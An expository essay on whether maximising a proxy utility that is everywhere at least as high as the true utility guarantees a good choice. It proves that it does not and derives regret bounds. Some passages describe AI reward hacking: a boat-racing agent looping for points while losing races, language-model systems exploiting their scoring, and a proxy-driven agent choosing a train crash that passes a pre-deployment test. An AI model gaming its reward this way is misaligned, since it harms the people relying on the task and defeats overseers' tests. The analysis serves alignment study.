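# Does maximising a utility function that is everywhere at least as high as the true one also maximise the true one?

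## The question and the ideas it rests on

In decision theory, the study of how to choose well, a utility function assigns each option a number that measures how good it is, and a rational agent picks an option with the highest number. In practice, agents often use a substitute, as when a school that cares about education tracks test scores. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of when such substitutes do harm, Neth distinguishes the true utility function, which measures how good things really are, from the proxy utility function that is maximised in its place. Here U stands for true utility and V for proxy utility. The question is whether maximising V also maximises U when V is at least as high as U for every option, so that the proxy may overrate an option but never underrates one.

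A firm has to choose one project. The owners want profit, but the managers pick the project with the most revenue. Profit is revenue minus cost, and cost is never negative, so revenue is never below profit. Have the managers acted rationally by the standard of profit?

| Project | Revenue (V), $m | Cost, $m | Profit (U), $m |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 |

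With these numbers they have not, because they pick A and B would have made three million dollars more profit. But if A had cost five million instead of nine, its profit would have been five million and the managers would have picked the right project. Revenue would still have been at or above profit in every row. So this example doesn't settle the general question, and answering it requires a few precisely defined terms.

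### Menus, maximisers, gaps and regret

The *menu* is the set of options available in one decision, here A, B and C. A *maximiser* of a function is an option on the menu with the highest value of that function. Project A is the maximiser of V, written x_V, and B is the maximiser of U, written x_U.

The *gap* at an option x is V(x) − U(x), the amount by which the proxy overstates the true utility. For the firm, the gap is the project's cost. *Regret* is U(x_U) − U(x_V), the true utility that the agent loses by choosing the proxy's maximiser. Regret is never negative, because no option on the menu has a higher U than x_U.

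Several options on a menu can maximise the same function. Suppose the firm finds a fourth project, D, with a revenue of 10, a cost of 6 and so a profit of 4. D ties with A on revenue and with B on profit.

| Menu | x_V | x_U | Gap at x_V | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | 9 | 3 |
| B, C | B | B | 3 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | A or D | B or D | 9 or 6 | 3 or 0 |

Removing A from the menu eliminates the regret without changing either function, so regret depends on the menu as well as on U and V. When D is added, regret also depends on how the managers break a tie in revenue, and they have no revenue-based reason to choose D. A large gap between V and U at the chosen option need not cause regret. For example, revenue overstates D's profit by six million dollars, yet D is still one of the two best choices.

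### Options with uncertain results

Each project so far has had a known result. A *lottery* is an option whose outcomes have stated probabilities, and its *expected utility* is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6.

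| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The walker should take the umbrella. The entry then changes the utilities to 4 for being dry but encumbered, 2 for being wet, and 8 for being dry with free hands. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The best choice among lotteries therefore depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility, as well as on their order.

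If V is at least as high as U for every outcome, then V's average is at least as high as U's for every lottery, provided that both averages use the same probabilities. "Option" can therefore mean either a certain outcome or a lottery.

### Two relations called dominance

V *pointwise dominates* U when V(x) ≥ U(x) for every option x. The definition allows equality, so every function pointwise dominates itself.

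Decision theorists more often use "dominance" for a relation between options. A *dominated option* does worse than some single alternative in every state. A state is whatever the agent does not control. Suppose the firm compares two more projects by profit and does not know how strong demand will be.

| Profit (U), $m | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Project E | 5 | 1 |
| Project F | 6 | 2 |

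F does better than E whatever happens, so the firm can usually discard E without estimating any probabilities. ("Usually", because dominance is contested when the choice is evidence about the state. In the Newcomb problem, a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she foresaw that the chooser would leave a second, open box containing a thousand dollars. Taking both boxes gives a thousand dollars more in either state, yet some decision theorists calculate expected utility in a way that favours taking only the closed one.)

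"Dominates" can describe a relation between options or between utility functions, and the two are easy to confuse. When option F dominates option E, we compare two options using one utility function, and the comparison is a reason to choose F. When utility function V dominates U, we compare the values the two functions give to the same option, so the relation doesn't compare one option with another. Any reason that dominance between options gives for choosing therefore doesn't carry over to V just because V lies above U.

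### The tempting argument

There is a natural argument that pointwise dominance leads to good choices. Because V is at least as high as U for every option, the highest V on the menu is at least as high as the highest U. The agent attains this highest V by picking x_V. On this argument, it can hardly have chosen badly by the standard of U, since the level it reached is at least as high as the highest U.

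Much of this is right. Since x_V maximises V, V(x_V) ≥ V(x_U), and dominance at x_U gives V(x_U) ≥ U(x_U). Putting the two together,

max V ≥ max U.

The same result follows from a general inequality that holds for any two functions f and g on the same menu, as long as the maxima exist:

max f − max g ≤ max (f − g).

Substituting U for f and V for g makes the right-hand side the largest value of U(x) − V(x), which is at most zero because of dominance. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) uses this inequality for a similar purpose in a proof. The proof starts from a bound on how far a true objective can exceed a proxy objective at each policy (a rule for acting) and derives a bound on how far the best true value can exceed the best proxy value.

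The argument also draws on a practical concern that an agent may never try a good option if it undervalues it. An agent whose V is never too low cannot make that mistake. The firm's managers, for example, will never mistake a profitable project for a worthless one by looking at its revenue. From there, one could easily assume that raising V must also raise U.

The argument is partly right, since the firm's highest revenue, 10, does exceed its highest profit, 4. But the project with revenue of 10 earns a profit of 1. The argument fails at its last step because the height of V at x_V is not an amount of U.

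### When "V is at least U" means anything

The argument also requires that V and U can be compared, which is often impossible in standard decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains why with the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure how strong these preferences are relative to each other, one offers the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusts the odds until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. But the traveller's preferences do not determine which numbers to assign to Amsterdam and Cardiff.

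| Destination | First scale | Second scale | Second scale minus 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | −9 |
| Bangkok | 3/4 | 4 | −6 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 | −5 |

The second scale is four times the first plus one. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences over lotteries, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Decision theorists say utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means we can choose the unit and the zero freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

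The scale in the second column is above the first everywhere, so it pointwise dominates it. Subtracting ten reverses the relation, yet all three columns describe one traveller with one set of preferences. So if the zero points of U and V can both be set freely, "V dominates U" reflects only a choice of numbers. On any finite menu, adding a large enough constant to V would make it true without changing the agent's choices.

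Economists and philosophers have worked out when a comparison like this is meaningful, but for the welfare of different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls the claim that one person's welfare is at least as great as another's a "level comparison", which is meaningful only if it stays true under every permitted way of rewriting the numbers. Pointwise dominance is a set of level comparisons, one for each option, between two utility functions instead of two people. The encyclopedia's conditions therefore carry over as follows.

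| What U and V have in common | Is "V(x) ≥ U(x)" meaningful? | Is the size of the gap meaningful? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; each has its own unit and zero | No | No |
| A unit, but separate zeros | No | Only differences between the gaps at two options |
| An order of levels; any rewriting must stretch both functions in the same way | Yes | No |
| A unit and a zero | Yes | Yes, in the shared unit |

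Revenue and profit meet the most demanding condition in the table because both are measured in dollars, and zero dollars is the same amount in each. Step counts and health do not meet even the weakest condition. The claim that eight thousand steps is "at least as much" as somebody's health is neither true nor false without a way to convert one into the other.

The same restriction applies when researchers measure proxy errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a paper on language-model systems that learn to exploit the way they are scored, defines such a gap as average proxy reward minus average true reward. It does so only for rewards on a declared common scale, because changing the proxy's units or offset changes the gap.

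Values can be compared on a shared scale without using money. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) puts human values and an agent's values on one calibrated scale, where 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best. In the paper's example, the agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The people involved would like both trains to go straight on and dislike needless turns. The trains crash if both turn.

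| Setting of the switches | Human value (U) | Agent's value (V) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The agent's utility function V is never below the true one, U, and the calibration makes this comparison meaningful. The agent maximises V by choosing the crash, which gives a regret of 0.9, the largest possible on this menu.

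Regret requires fewer assumptions than the gap. It is the difference between two values of U, so it depends on U's unit but not on its zero. V matters only because it determines x_V, which stays the same when V's unit or zero changes. An agent's regret is therefore well defined even where the statement that V dominates U is not.

### What "rational with respect to U" means here

Unless otherwise stated, a choice is rational with respect to U if it maximises U on the menu, or expected U when the options are lotteries, so that its regret is zero. This follows the usual view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) is devoted to the rivals of expected utility theory, but it still describes that theory as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, the rationality of taking suitable means to one's ends. The rivals address infinite values,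 goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk, none of which arises when a firm chooses among three projects with known profits.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), a study of when a group counts as a single agent, formally defines what it means to respond rationally to a utility function U. For each situation an agent might face, the paper considers the set of policies that a rational agent with utility function U could adopt. On its main definition, "best response", these are the policies that maximise expected U. An agent responds rationally to U if, in every situation, the policy it adopts belongs to that situation's set.

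The definition depends only on what the agent does. The agent doesn't have to know, think about or want U. If the managers choose by revenue and pick the most profitable project, their choice is rational with respect to profit, however little they thought about costs. Jørgensen and his co-authors point out the degenerate case in which U is constant, so every policy maximises it. If all the projects were equally profitable, any choice among them would be rational with respect to profit.

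On the default reading, the question is whether every maximiser of V must also maximise U if V(x) ≥ U(x) for every option on the menu. The guarantee has to cover every maximiser of V because there may be ties, and an agent that consults only V might choose any of the tied options. Weaker readings require only that the choice be good enough by U, for instance, or sensible given what the agent knew, and they change some of the answers.

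## Why dominance alone guarantees nothing

On the default reading, the answer is no. The firm is a counterexample, because its managers maximised revenue, which dominates profit, and gave up three million dollars by doing so. Dominance alone does not rule out any option on the menu, not even the worst one.

### Any option can be the maximiser

If the true utility function U has an upper bound on the menu, then for every option z, some function V dominates U and has z as its only maximiser.

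To prove this, let m be the maximum of U (or its least upper bound, if the menu is infinite and has no best option). Define V by

V(z) = m + 1, and V(x) = U(x) for every other option x.

Since U(z) is at most m, V(z) = m + 1 is greater than U(z). V equals U at every other option, so V dominates U. V is also at most m at those other options, so z is the only option that maximises V.

The argument works however good or bad z is. If z is the worst option, an agent that maximises V suffers the largest possible regret on the menu, max U − min U. U must be bounded above for the proof to work, because otherwise V would be unbounded above too and no option would maximise it. U is always bounded above on a finite menu.

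An agent usually knows V but not U, and reversing their roles in the proof covers this case. Fix V, assume it has a lower bound, and pick any option z. Let U(z) = V(z), and let U at every other option be one less than the lower bound of V. Then V dominates U, and z is the only option that maximises U. So an agent that knows V exactly, but knows about U only that it never exceeds V, cannot rule out any option as the best one.

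Raising a single value is only one way to build a misleading V. The table applies it to the firm, along with two others.

| Project | Profit (U), $m | V raised at A only | Constant V | V = 8 − U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Maximiser | B | A | A, B or C | A |

Suppose V is a constant at or above the highest profit any project could earn. V is then at least as high as profit for every project, but every project also maximises V. So even if the owners know that the managers maximised V, they can't infer which project the managers chose.

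Adding a large enough constant c to any bounded function W gives a function that dominates U and ranks the options exactly as W does, so dominance is compatible with any ranking. The constant must be at least as large as the biggest value of U(x) − W(x). The function V = 8 − U is an example, with W = −U and c = 8. It ranks the projects in reverse order of profit, so the managers choose A, even though V is exactly right about B, the best project. When the zero points of U and V were free, adding a constant only relabelled the values. Here both functions are in dollars, so the constant is a real overstatement.

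### The overstatement a bad choice requires

The proof raised V(z) to m + 1, but any value above m would be enough. The overstatement at z therefore only has to exceed m − U(z), which is the regret from choosing z.

The same quantity is also the least an outsider must pay to get someone to choose z. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who can influence people's choices only by promising non-negative payments that depend on what they do. Adding such payments to U produces a function that dominates U. Monderer and Tennenholtz remark that large enough payments can bring about any outcome, and they show that the least the outsider must spend in a finite game is the sum, over the players, of the most each could gain by being the only one to depart from the outcome the outsider wants. With one player, this sum reduces to max U − U(z).

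So an outsider who wants profit-minded managers to choose A has to offer them three million dollars for choosing it, plus a small extra amount to make A their only best choice. Getting them to choose B costs nothing, or just the small extra amount if B were tied.

With several players, an outsider can sometimes change behaviour by overstating payoffs without paying anything. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent gets 6 from the fast provider or 4 from the slow one if it is the only user, and half as much if both agents choose the same provider. The outsider promises agent 1 a bonus of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a bonus of 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, agent 1 now does better with the fast provider and agent 2 with the slow one, so they choose different providers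 and the outsider pays neither bonus. The inflated payoffs changed the agents' behaviour even though they equalled the true payoffs at the outcome that occurred.

### A proxy that is right almost everywhere

One might hope that dominance would do better if V also had to be accurate on nearly every option. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1 and U(x) = x, so that 1 is the best option and 0 the worst. Let V equal U from 0.001 upwards, and below that let

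V(x) = x + 2(1 − 1000x).

The added term is 2 at x = 0 and falls to 0 at x = 0.001. V is continuous, dominates U, and equals U on 99.9 per cent of the options. But V is 2 at x = 0 and below 2 everywhere else, so its only maximiser is the worst option. The regret is 1, the largest possible.

The average gap in this example is only 0.001. Making the spike ten times narrower cuts the average gap to 0.0001 but leaves the regret at 1. A spot check would probably miss even the original spike, since comparing V with U on a hundred random options has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no difference. But the agent searches the whole menu for the highest value of V, which is in the spike.

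*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) discusses a practical case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly for points while losing every race. The paper represents this with two reward functions, one true and one observed, that agree on most paths the boat could take, but in the loop the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero.

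### The railway junction and Theorem 4.1

The railway junction described earlier is an instance of the general construction with four options. The agent in Cross and colleagues' example assigns the correct utility to three of the four settings. It assigns the crash 1.0 instead of 0.0, and since the best setting has a utility of 0.9, the crash becomes the only maximiser of the agent's utility function. Cross and colleagues don't describe this as dominance, but their table shows that the agent's utility is at least as high as the true one for every setting.

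The model also covers agents that maximise imperfectly. In one example, an agent reaches each state x with a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(kV(x)), where k is the agent's optimising power. At k = 0 the starting probabilities are unchanged, and as k grows the agent concentrates on the states with the highest V. Applying the formula to the junction, with equal starting probabilities for the four settings, gives these averages.

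| Optimising power (k) | Expected V | Expected U | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 70% |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.006 | 99% |

As power increases, the average of V, the agent's own measure, rises while the average of U falls. The average of V must stay above the average of U at every level of power.

Cross and colleagues use the example to illustrate a theorem about testing. In the theorem, a test before deployment guarantees that an agent's V differs from U on at most a fraction β of the possible states. They call V *catastrophic* if expected U falls to its minimum as optimising power grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and method of optimising. The theorem concerns how small β must be to rule out every catastrophic V.

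By Theorem 4.1, when the set of states X is finite, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and U is not constant and is below 1 everywhere, a catastrophic V can pass the test if and only if β ≥ 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. If β is smaller, V cannot differ from U at any state, so V equals U and is not catastrophic. For β ≥ 1/|X|, Cross and colleagues pick a state y where U is lowest, set V(y) = 1, and leave V equal to U everywhere else. V and U then differ only at y, so V passes the test, and y is V's only maximiser.

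This V dominates U, because U(y) is below 1 and the two functions agree elsewhere. It is the function from the general proof, with the worst state as z and 1 in place of m + 1. So any test that permits even one error also permits a catastrophic proxy, even if the test also requires V to dominate U. To exclude such a proxy for the junction, the test must permit errors on less than a quarter of the settings, which means none. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so the permitted error rate must be below a tenth of one per cent.

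The condition that U is below 1 everywhere matters because the general proof needs possible values above U's maximum, and a scale that stops at 1 may have none. If U(x_U) = 1 and no value function may exceed 1, dominance forces V(x_U) = 1. Then x_U is still among V's maximisers, and a bad state can tie with it but not beat it. An agent might still choose the bad state, but V is not catastrophic in the sense of Cross and colleagues, which requires every method of optimising to end badly. They construct catastrophic proxies for this case, when U takes at least three different values, by cutting the value of every perfect state to 0. Those proxies do not dominate U because they assign the best states less than their true value.

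Cross and colleagues also prove, in Theorem 5.1, that catastrophic proxies exist in continuous worlds however strict the test is, as long as it permits some disagreement. The proof uses a thin spike at a worst state, much like the one above. But every value function in that model must reach both 0 and 1. To meet this requirement and make the spike the only maximum, they trim the top of U and add a downward spike elsewhere. Their proxy is therefore lower than U in places, so the theorem is not evidence about dominance in the way that Theorem 4.1 is.

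### How much the counterexamples prove

These constructions show that bad cases exist, but not how often they occur, and Cross and colleagues concede that the spiked proxy in their continuous model is not natural. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, their informal companion to the paper, explains why it is hard to assign a probability to catastrophe. Even if one treats simpler value functions as more likely, a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and changing the language can make the probability as large or as small as one likes. The proofs therefore show that dominance doesn't guarantee a good choice, but they don't show that proxies which dominate usually lead to bad ones.

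*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a less contrived example. An agent moves among three states. The common state has a reward of 0. From there, an attempt to move to the intermediate state, which has a reward of −1, succeeds only with a small probability ε. One more move takes the agent to the goal, which has a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state. The agent may also stay in the common or intermediate state. The proxy reward equals the true reward except in the intermediate state, where it is M/20 instead of −1, as if getting close to the goal were worth something in itself.

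The options are policies. U is a policy's average true reward per step, and V is its average proxy reward per step. The proxy reward is at least as high as the true reward in every state, so V is at least as high as U for every policy. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the averages are as follows.

| Policy | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Reach the intermediate state and stay there | −1 | 5 |

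An agent that always moves on collects the reward of 100 only about once every 102 steps, whereas one that stays in the intermediate state collects a proxy reward of 5 at every step. The maximiser of V therefore earns a true reward of −1 on average, the worst result any policy can have. Marklund and colleagues' conditions imply that the same thing happens for any positive M whenever ε is below 1/19. A modest bonus in a state where the agent can remain is enough to cause this, even if the proxy has no spike at an absurd option.

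### The faulty step

The tempting argument for dominance rested on a chain of inequalities that is perfectly correct:

V(x_V) ≥ V(x_U) ≥ U(x_U).

For the firm the chain reads 10 ≥ 7 ≥ 4, and for the railway junction 1.0 ≥ 0.9 ≥ 0.9.

Showing that x_V is a good choice would require replacing V(x_V) at the left-hand end with U(x_V). Dominance doesn't justify this, because it gives only an upper limit, U(x_V) ≤ V(x_V). Both U(x_V) and U(x_U) are at or below V(x_V), but U(x_V) may still be far below U(x_U). At the junction, U(x_V) is 0.

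If V had been at or below U everywhere, the replacement would have worked, because U(x_V) would be at least V(x_V). An agent maximising V could then count on getting at least the value V assigns to its choice. When V is at or above U instead, the agent can't count on this unless some further condition limits the gap between V and U at that choice.

### What does follow

The chain does establish that no option on the menu has a true utility above V(x_V). Mathematicians routinely use this kind of ceiling in optimisation. When a problem is too hard to solve directly, they solve an easier one, called a relaxation, whose best value is at least as high. Castelli (2021), in *Relaxations and Bounds*, lists two ways to obtain a relaxation. One is to enlarge the menu, and the other is to replace the objective with a function that is the same or larger everywhere, which is pointwise dominance. Ralphs,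 in *Computational Integer Programming*, says that the main purpose of a relaxation is to obtain an upper bound, and that the bound is valid only if the relaxed problem is solved to optimality. The value of V at an option that only comes close to maximising it is therefore not guaranteed to be a ceiling.

Lagrangian relaxation, one of the methods Ralphs covers, constructs such a V deliberately. Suppose a budget makes the problem hard. The method removes the strict limit and instead adds to each option's value a price times the amount the option leaves unspent. This addition is never negative for options within the budget, so the new objective dominates the old one on them. It also favours cheaper options for a reason unrelated to their true value.

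An upper bound can be close to the true maximum even when the option that attains it is far from the best one. In an example of Castelli's, the task is to maximise x₁ + 0.64x₂ in whole numbers, subject to two constraints. If fractions are also allowed, the maximum is 5.098, at roughly x₁ = 1.95 and x₂ = 4.92. The best whole-number solution is worth 5, so the bound is only 2 per cent too high. But that solution is x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0, far from the fractional one, and rounding the fractional one to a permitted solution, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4, gives only 4.56. Castelli's example adds options and leaves the objective unchanged, but the same point applies when the objective is replaced by one that is everywhere at least as high.

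For the firm, the ceiling is the highest revenue, ten million dollars. If somebody offers the owners twelve million to abandon all three projects, they can accept without looking at the costs, because no project can make more than ten million in profit. If the offer is two million, they can't decide from revenue alone. Project B would make a profit of four million, but the project with the highest revenue would make only one million.

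## Bounds that restore a guarantee

Several kinds of limit on the gap at the chosen option are enough to guarantee a good choice, and most follow from one equation for regret.

### Where regret comes from

Start from the definition of regret, then subtract and add V(x_V):

U(x_U) − U(x_V) = [U(x_U) − V(x_V)] + [V(x_V) − U(x_V)].

The right-hand bracket is the gap at the chosen option. The left-hand bracket is max U − max V, and dominance keeps it at or below zero, because no option has a true utility above the highest V. So

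regret = gap at x_V − (max V − max U) ≤ gap at x_V.

The equation holds for any two functions, and the inequality needs dominance. The cases from the previous section fit it as follows.

| Case | Gap at x_V | max V − max U | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, $m | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Railway junction | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Three-state agent, M = 100, per step | 6 | 4.03 | 1.97 |

Revenue overstates project A's profit by nine million dollars. A's profit is three million dollars below that of the most profitable project, so choosing A forgoes three million dollars. The other six million of the overstatement does not increase that loss.

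The inequality lets the owners bound their loss after the managers have chosen A, using only A's cost and not the costs of B and C. If A cost nine million, the choice has lost them at most nine million, and if A cost nothing, it has lost them nothing.

Without dominance, that check would not bound the regret. Suppose V = U = 1 at the chosen option, but V assigns 0 to another option whose true value is 10. The gap at the chosen option is 0, but the regret is 9. Dominance rules this case out because a dominating V never rates an option below its true value.

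Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a closely related bound for any objective and any proxy. They use it to analyse agents that have to learn from a fixed set of past data. In the notation used here, it is

regret ≤ min over x of ([U(x_U) − U(x)] + [U(x) − V(x)]) + max over x of [V(x) − U(x)].

The two brackets inside the minimum add up to U(x_U) − V(x). This is smallest at x_V, where it equals max U − max V. The bound therefore differs from the equation above only in using the largest gap on the menu instead of the gap at x_V.

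Buckman and his co-authors point out an asymmetry in this bound. The minimum is small if there is at least one good option that V doesn't badly underrate, but the maximum is small only if V overrates no option by much. On a menu of a thousand options, a proxy can underrate 999 of them and cause no regret if it is right about the best one. But overrating a single option by a large amount can cause the largest regret on the menu, as the spiked proxy did. Dominance rules out underrating, which is the less dangerous error, and allows overrating.

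### Limits on the overstatement

The simplest condition is that V is tight at its own maximiser, meaning that V(x_V) = U(x_V). The gap there is then zero, and so is the regret, however far V overstates the other options. If project A had cost nothing, its profit would have been ten million dollars, and no other project could have matched that because none has revenue above seven million.

An agent rarely knows in advance that V will be tight where it ends up. It may know that V never overstates anything by more than some amount ε:

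U(x) ≤ V(x) ≤ U(x) + ε for every option x.

The gap at x_V is then at most ε, so the regret is at most ε. For example, if no project costs more than $2 million, the managers might choose one with a revenue of $10 million and a profit of $8 million over one with a revenue of $9.5 million and no costs. They lose $1.5 million in profit, and they can never lose more than $2 million. If the agent only comes within η of the highest V, its regret is at most ε + η.

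If V is within ε of U at every option but may be above or below it, an agent that maximises V can lose up to 2ε of U, because it may overrate a worse option by ε and underrate the best one by ε. This is twice the maximum loss when V can only be too high.

*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft on how agents sense and control their surroundings, covers both cases with one theorem. The regret from maximising V is at most the spread of V(x) − U(x), which is the highest difference across all options minus the lowest. The regret is therefore at most 2ε if the differences lie between −ε and ε, and at most ε if they lie between 0 and ε. No smaller bound follows from the spread alone. Suppose two options have true utilities of 0 and ε, and V is ε for both. The spread is ε, and an agent maximising V may choose the option with true utility 0, which gives a regret of ε.

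For the firm, the differences are the costs of 9, 3 and 1, so the spread is 8, well above the actual regret of 3. The theorem also applies to proxies that overstate every value by a lot. If every project cost between five and seven million dollars, the managers could lose at most two million by choosing on revenue, even though revenue would overstate every profit by at least five million.

Csaky warns that a small error at the selected option doesn't justify maximising a proxy, and that the errors must be controlled across all the options. This is true of proxies in general, as the example of the hidden option worth 10 showed. But a small gap at the selected option is enough if the proxy is known to be at least as high as U everywhere.

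Some overstatements grow with the size of the thing measured, and for these a ratio is more useful than a difference. Suppose that for some number c ≥ 1,

0 ≤ U(x) ≤ V(x) ≤ c·U(x) for every option x.

Then the agent secures at least 1/c of the best true utility:

U(x_V) ≥ V(x_V)/c ≥ V(x_U)/c ≥ U(x_U)/c.

The outer steps use the limits on V, and the middle step holds because x_V maximises V. If every project's profit is at least half of its revenue, then c = 2. Suppose the highest revenue of any project is ten million dollars. That project makes a profit of at least five million, and no project can make a profit of more than ten million. The managers therefore get at least half of the best possible profit.

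As with differences, only the variation in the overstatement matters. If every project has a profit margin between 20 and 25 per cent, revenue is four to five times profit. Choosing the project with the highest revenue then guarantees at least four fifths of the highest possible profit. The original firm's margins vary much more, from 10 per cent for A to 57 per cent for B and 75 per cent for C, and A, which has the lowest margin, has the highest revenue.

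A bound on the ratio of U to V requires them to share a zero and a unit, while a bound on the spread of their differences requires only a shared unit. A ratio bound is also impossible when some projects lose money, because c times a negative profit is always less than revenue.

### Errors that repeat over time

Many agents collect utility at every step instead of once, so even a small error at each step could add up. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) calculates how much utility an agent can lose this way.

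In their model, an agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A utility received t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as one received now. The discounted total, called the return, is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Write J_U(π) for the expected return of a policy π by the true utility and J_V(π) for its expected return by the proxy. If the proxy is within ε of the true utility at every step, the two returns differ by at most

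ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

This bound holds for every policy, so the agent may overrate its own policy by up to ε/(1 − γ) and underrate the best policy by up to the same amount. An agent that perfectly maximises J_V therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in true return (Theorem 9 of the paper). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 and the agent loses at most 2. A γ closer to 1 raises the maximum loss, but the loss never exceeds a share 2ε of the highest possible return.

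Tětek and colleagues show with an example that the bound can't be improved. The agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Their true utilities are 1 and 1 − 2ε, but the proxy gives both 1 − ε. The agent is indifferent, so it may take the worse action forever. It then loses 2ε at every step and 2ε/(1 − γ) in total.

The proxy in that example doesn't dominate, because it underrates the better action by ε. If the proxy overstated the utility of each step by between 0 and ε, J_V would exceed J_U by between 0 and ε/(1 − γ), and the maximum loss would be ε/(1 − γ), half as much. Changing the true utilities in the example to 1 and 1 − ε, and the proxy to 1 for both actions, shows that this bound can't be improved.

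When errors are random, averaging over many steps may not help much, because the agent acts on the errors at each step as they arise. In a variant of the example, the proxy's error for each action is +ε or −ε with equal probability, except that no value may exceed 1. The two actions look equally good a quarter of the time. If the agent takes the worse one whenever they tie, it loses ε/2 per step on average, a quarter of the worst-case loss.

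The paper is mainly about agents that can modify themselves, and Theorem 9 also applies to them. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function but perfect optimisation doesn't get worse over time. An agent that has the right utility function but falls short of the best return by up to ε can get worse, because it discounts the future and so may accept a change to itself that does great damage much later. Measured from step t, its loss can grow in proportion to 1/γ^(t−1) until it reaches the maximum possible. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it could reach that maximum after about 920 steps.

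### When the proxy understates

If V(x) ≤ U(x) for every option, the agent has the guarantee that a dominating V lacks:

U(x_V) ≥ V(x_V) = max V.

The agent knows this minimum before it acts. Suppose the firm's managers choose projects by contracted profit, the part of each project's profit that signed contracts already guarantee.

| Project | Profit (U), $m | Contracted profit (V), $m |
|---|---|---|
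| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2.5 |

They choose C, knowing that it will earn at least 2.5 million dollars. It earns 3 million, so their regret is 1 million. In general,

regret ≤ max U − max V ≤ U(x_U) − V(x_U),

which means that the regret can't exceed the amount by which V understates the best option. For the firm, this amount is 2 million. If V is tight at x_U, the regret is zero. Had B's contracts guaranteed its full profit of 4 million, the managers would have chosen B, because no other project could have had a contracted profit that high.

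To guarantee that the agent maximises U, an upper bound must equal U at the option the agent chooses, while a lower bound must equal U at the best option. The agent can check an upper bound after choosing, by finding out the true value of its choice, but to check a lower bound it would have to know which option was best. A lower bound does give the agent a minimum it can rely on in advance, so designers sometimes prefer one when they are unsure of U.

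Machine learning has a standard use for lower bounds. Suppose a program has to flag which medical scans show a tumour. One measure of its success is the Jaccard index, the number of correctly flagged scans divided by the number it flagged or should have flagged. The program scores each scan and flags those with positive scores. The index changes only when a score crosses zero, so small adjustments to the program usually have no effect on the index. This is a problem for training methods that improve a program through many small adjustments.

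*Calibrated Surrogate Maximization of Linear-fractional Utility in Binary Classification* (Bao and Sugiyama, 2020) replaces measures such as the Jaccard index with smooth ones, called surrogate utilities. These use a smooth penalty that is never smaller than the usual count of 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. A correctly flagged scan then earns at most full credit, and a wrongly flagged one is penalised at least as much as before. The surrogate V is therefore at or below the true measure U for every program. If training finds a program with V = 0.7, its Jaccard index is at least 0.7, as long as both measures refer to the same population of scans.

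This is a minimum, and some other program might score much higher. If a program can separate the two groups of scans perfectly, V approaches U as the scores become more extreme, so in the limit the lower bound is tight at the best program. When the groups overlap, V remains below U at the best program, so the argument from tightness doesn't apply.

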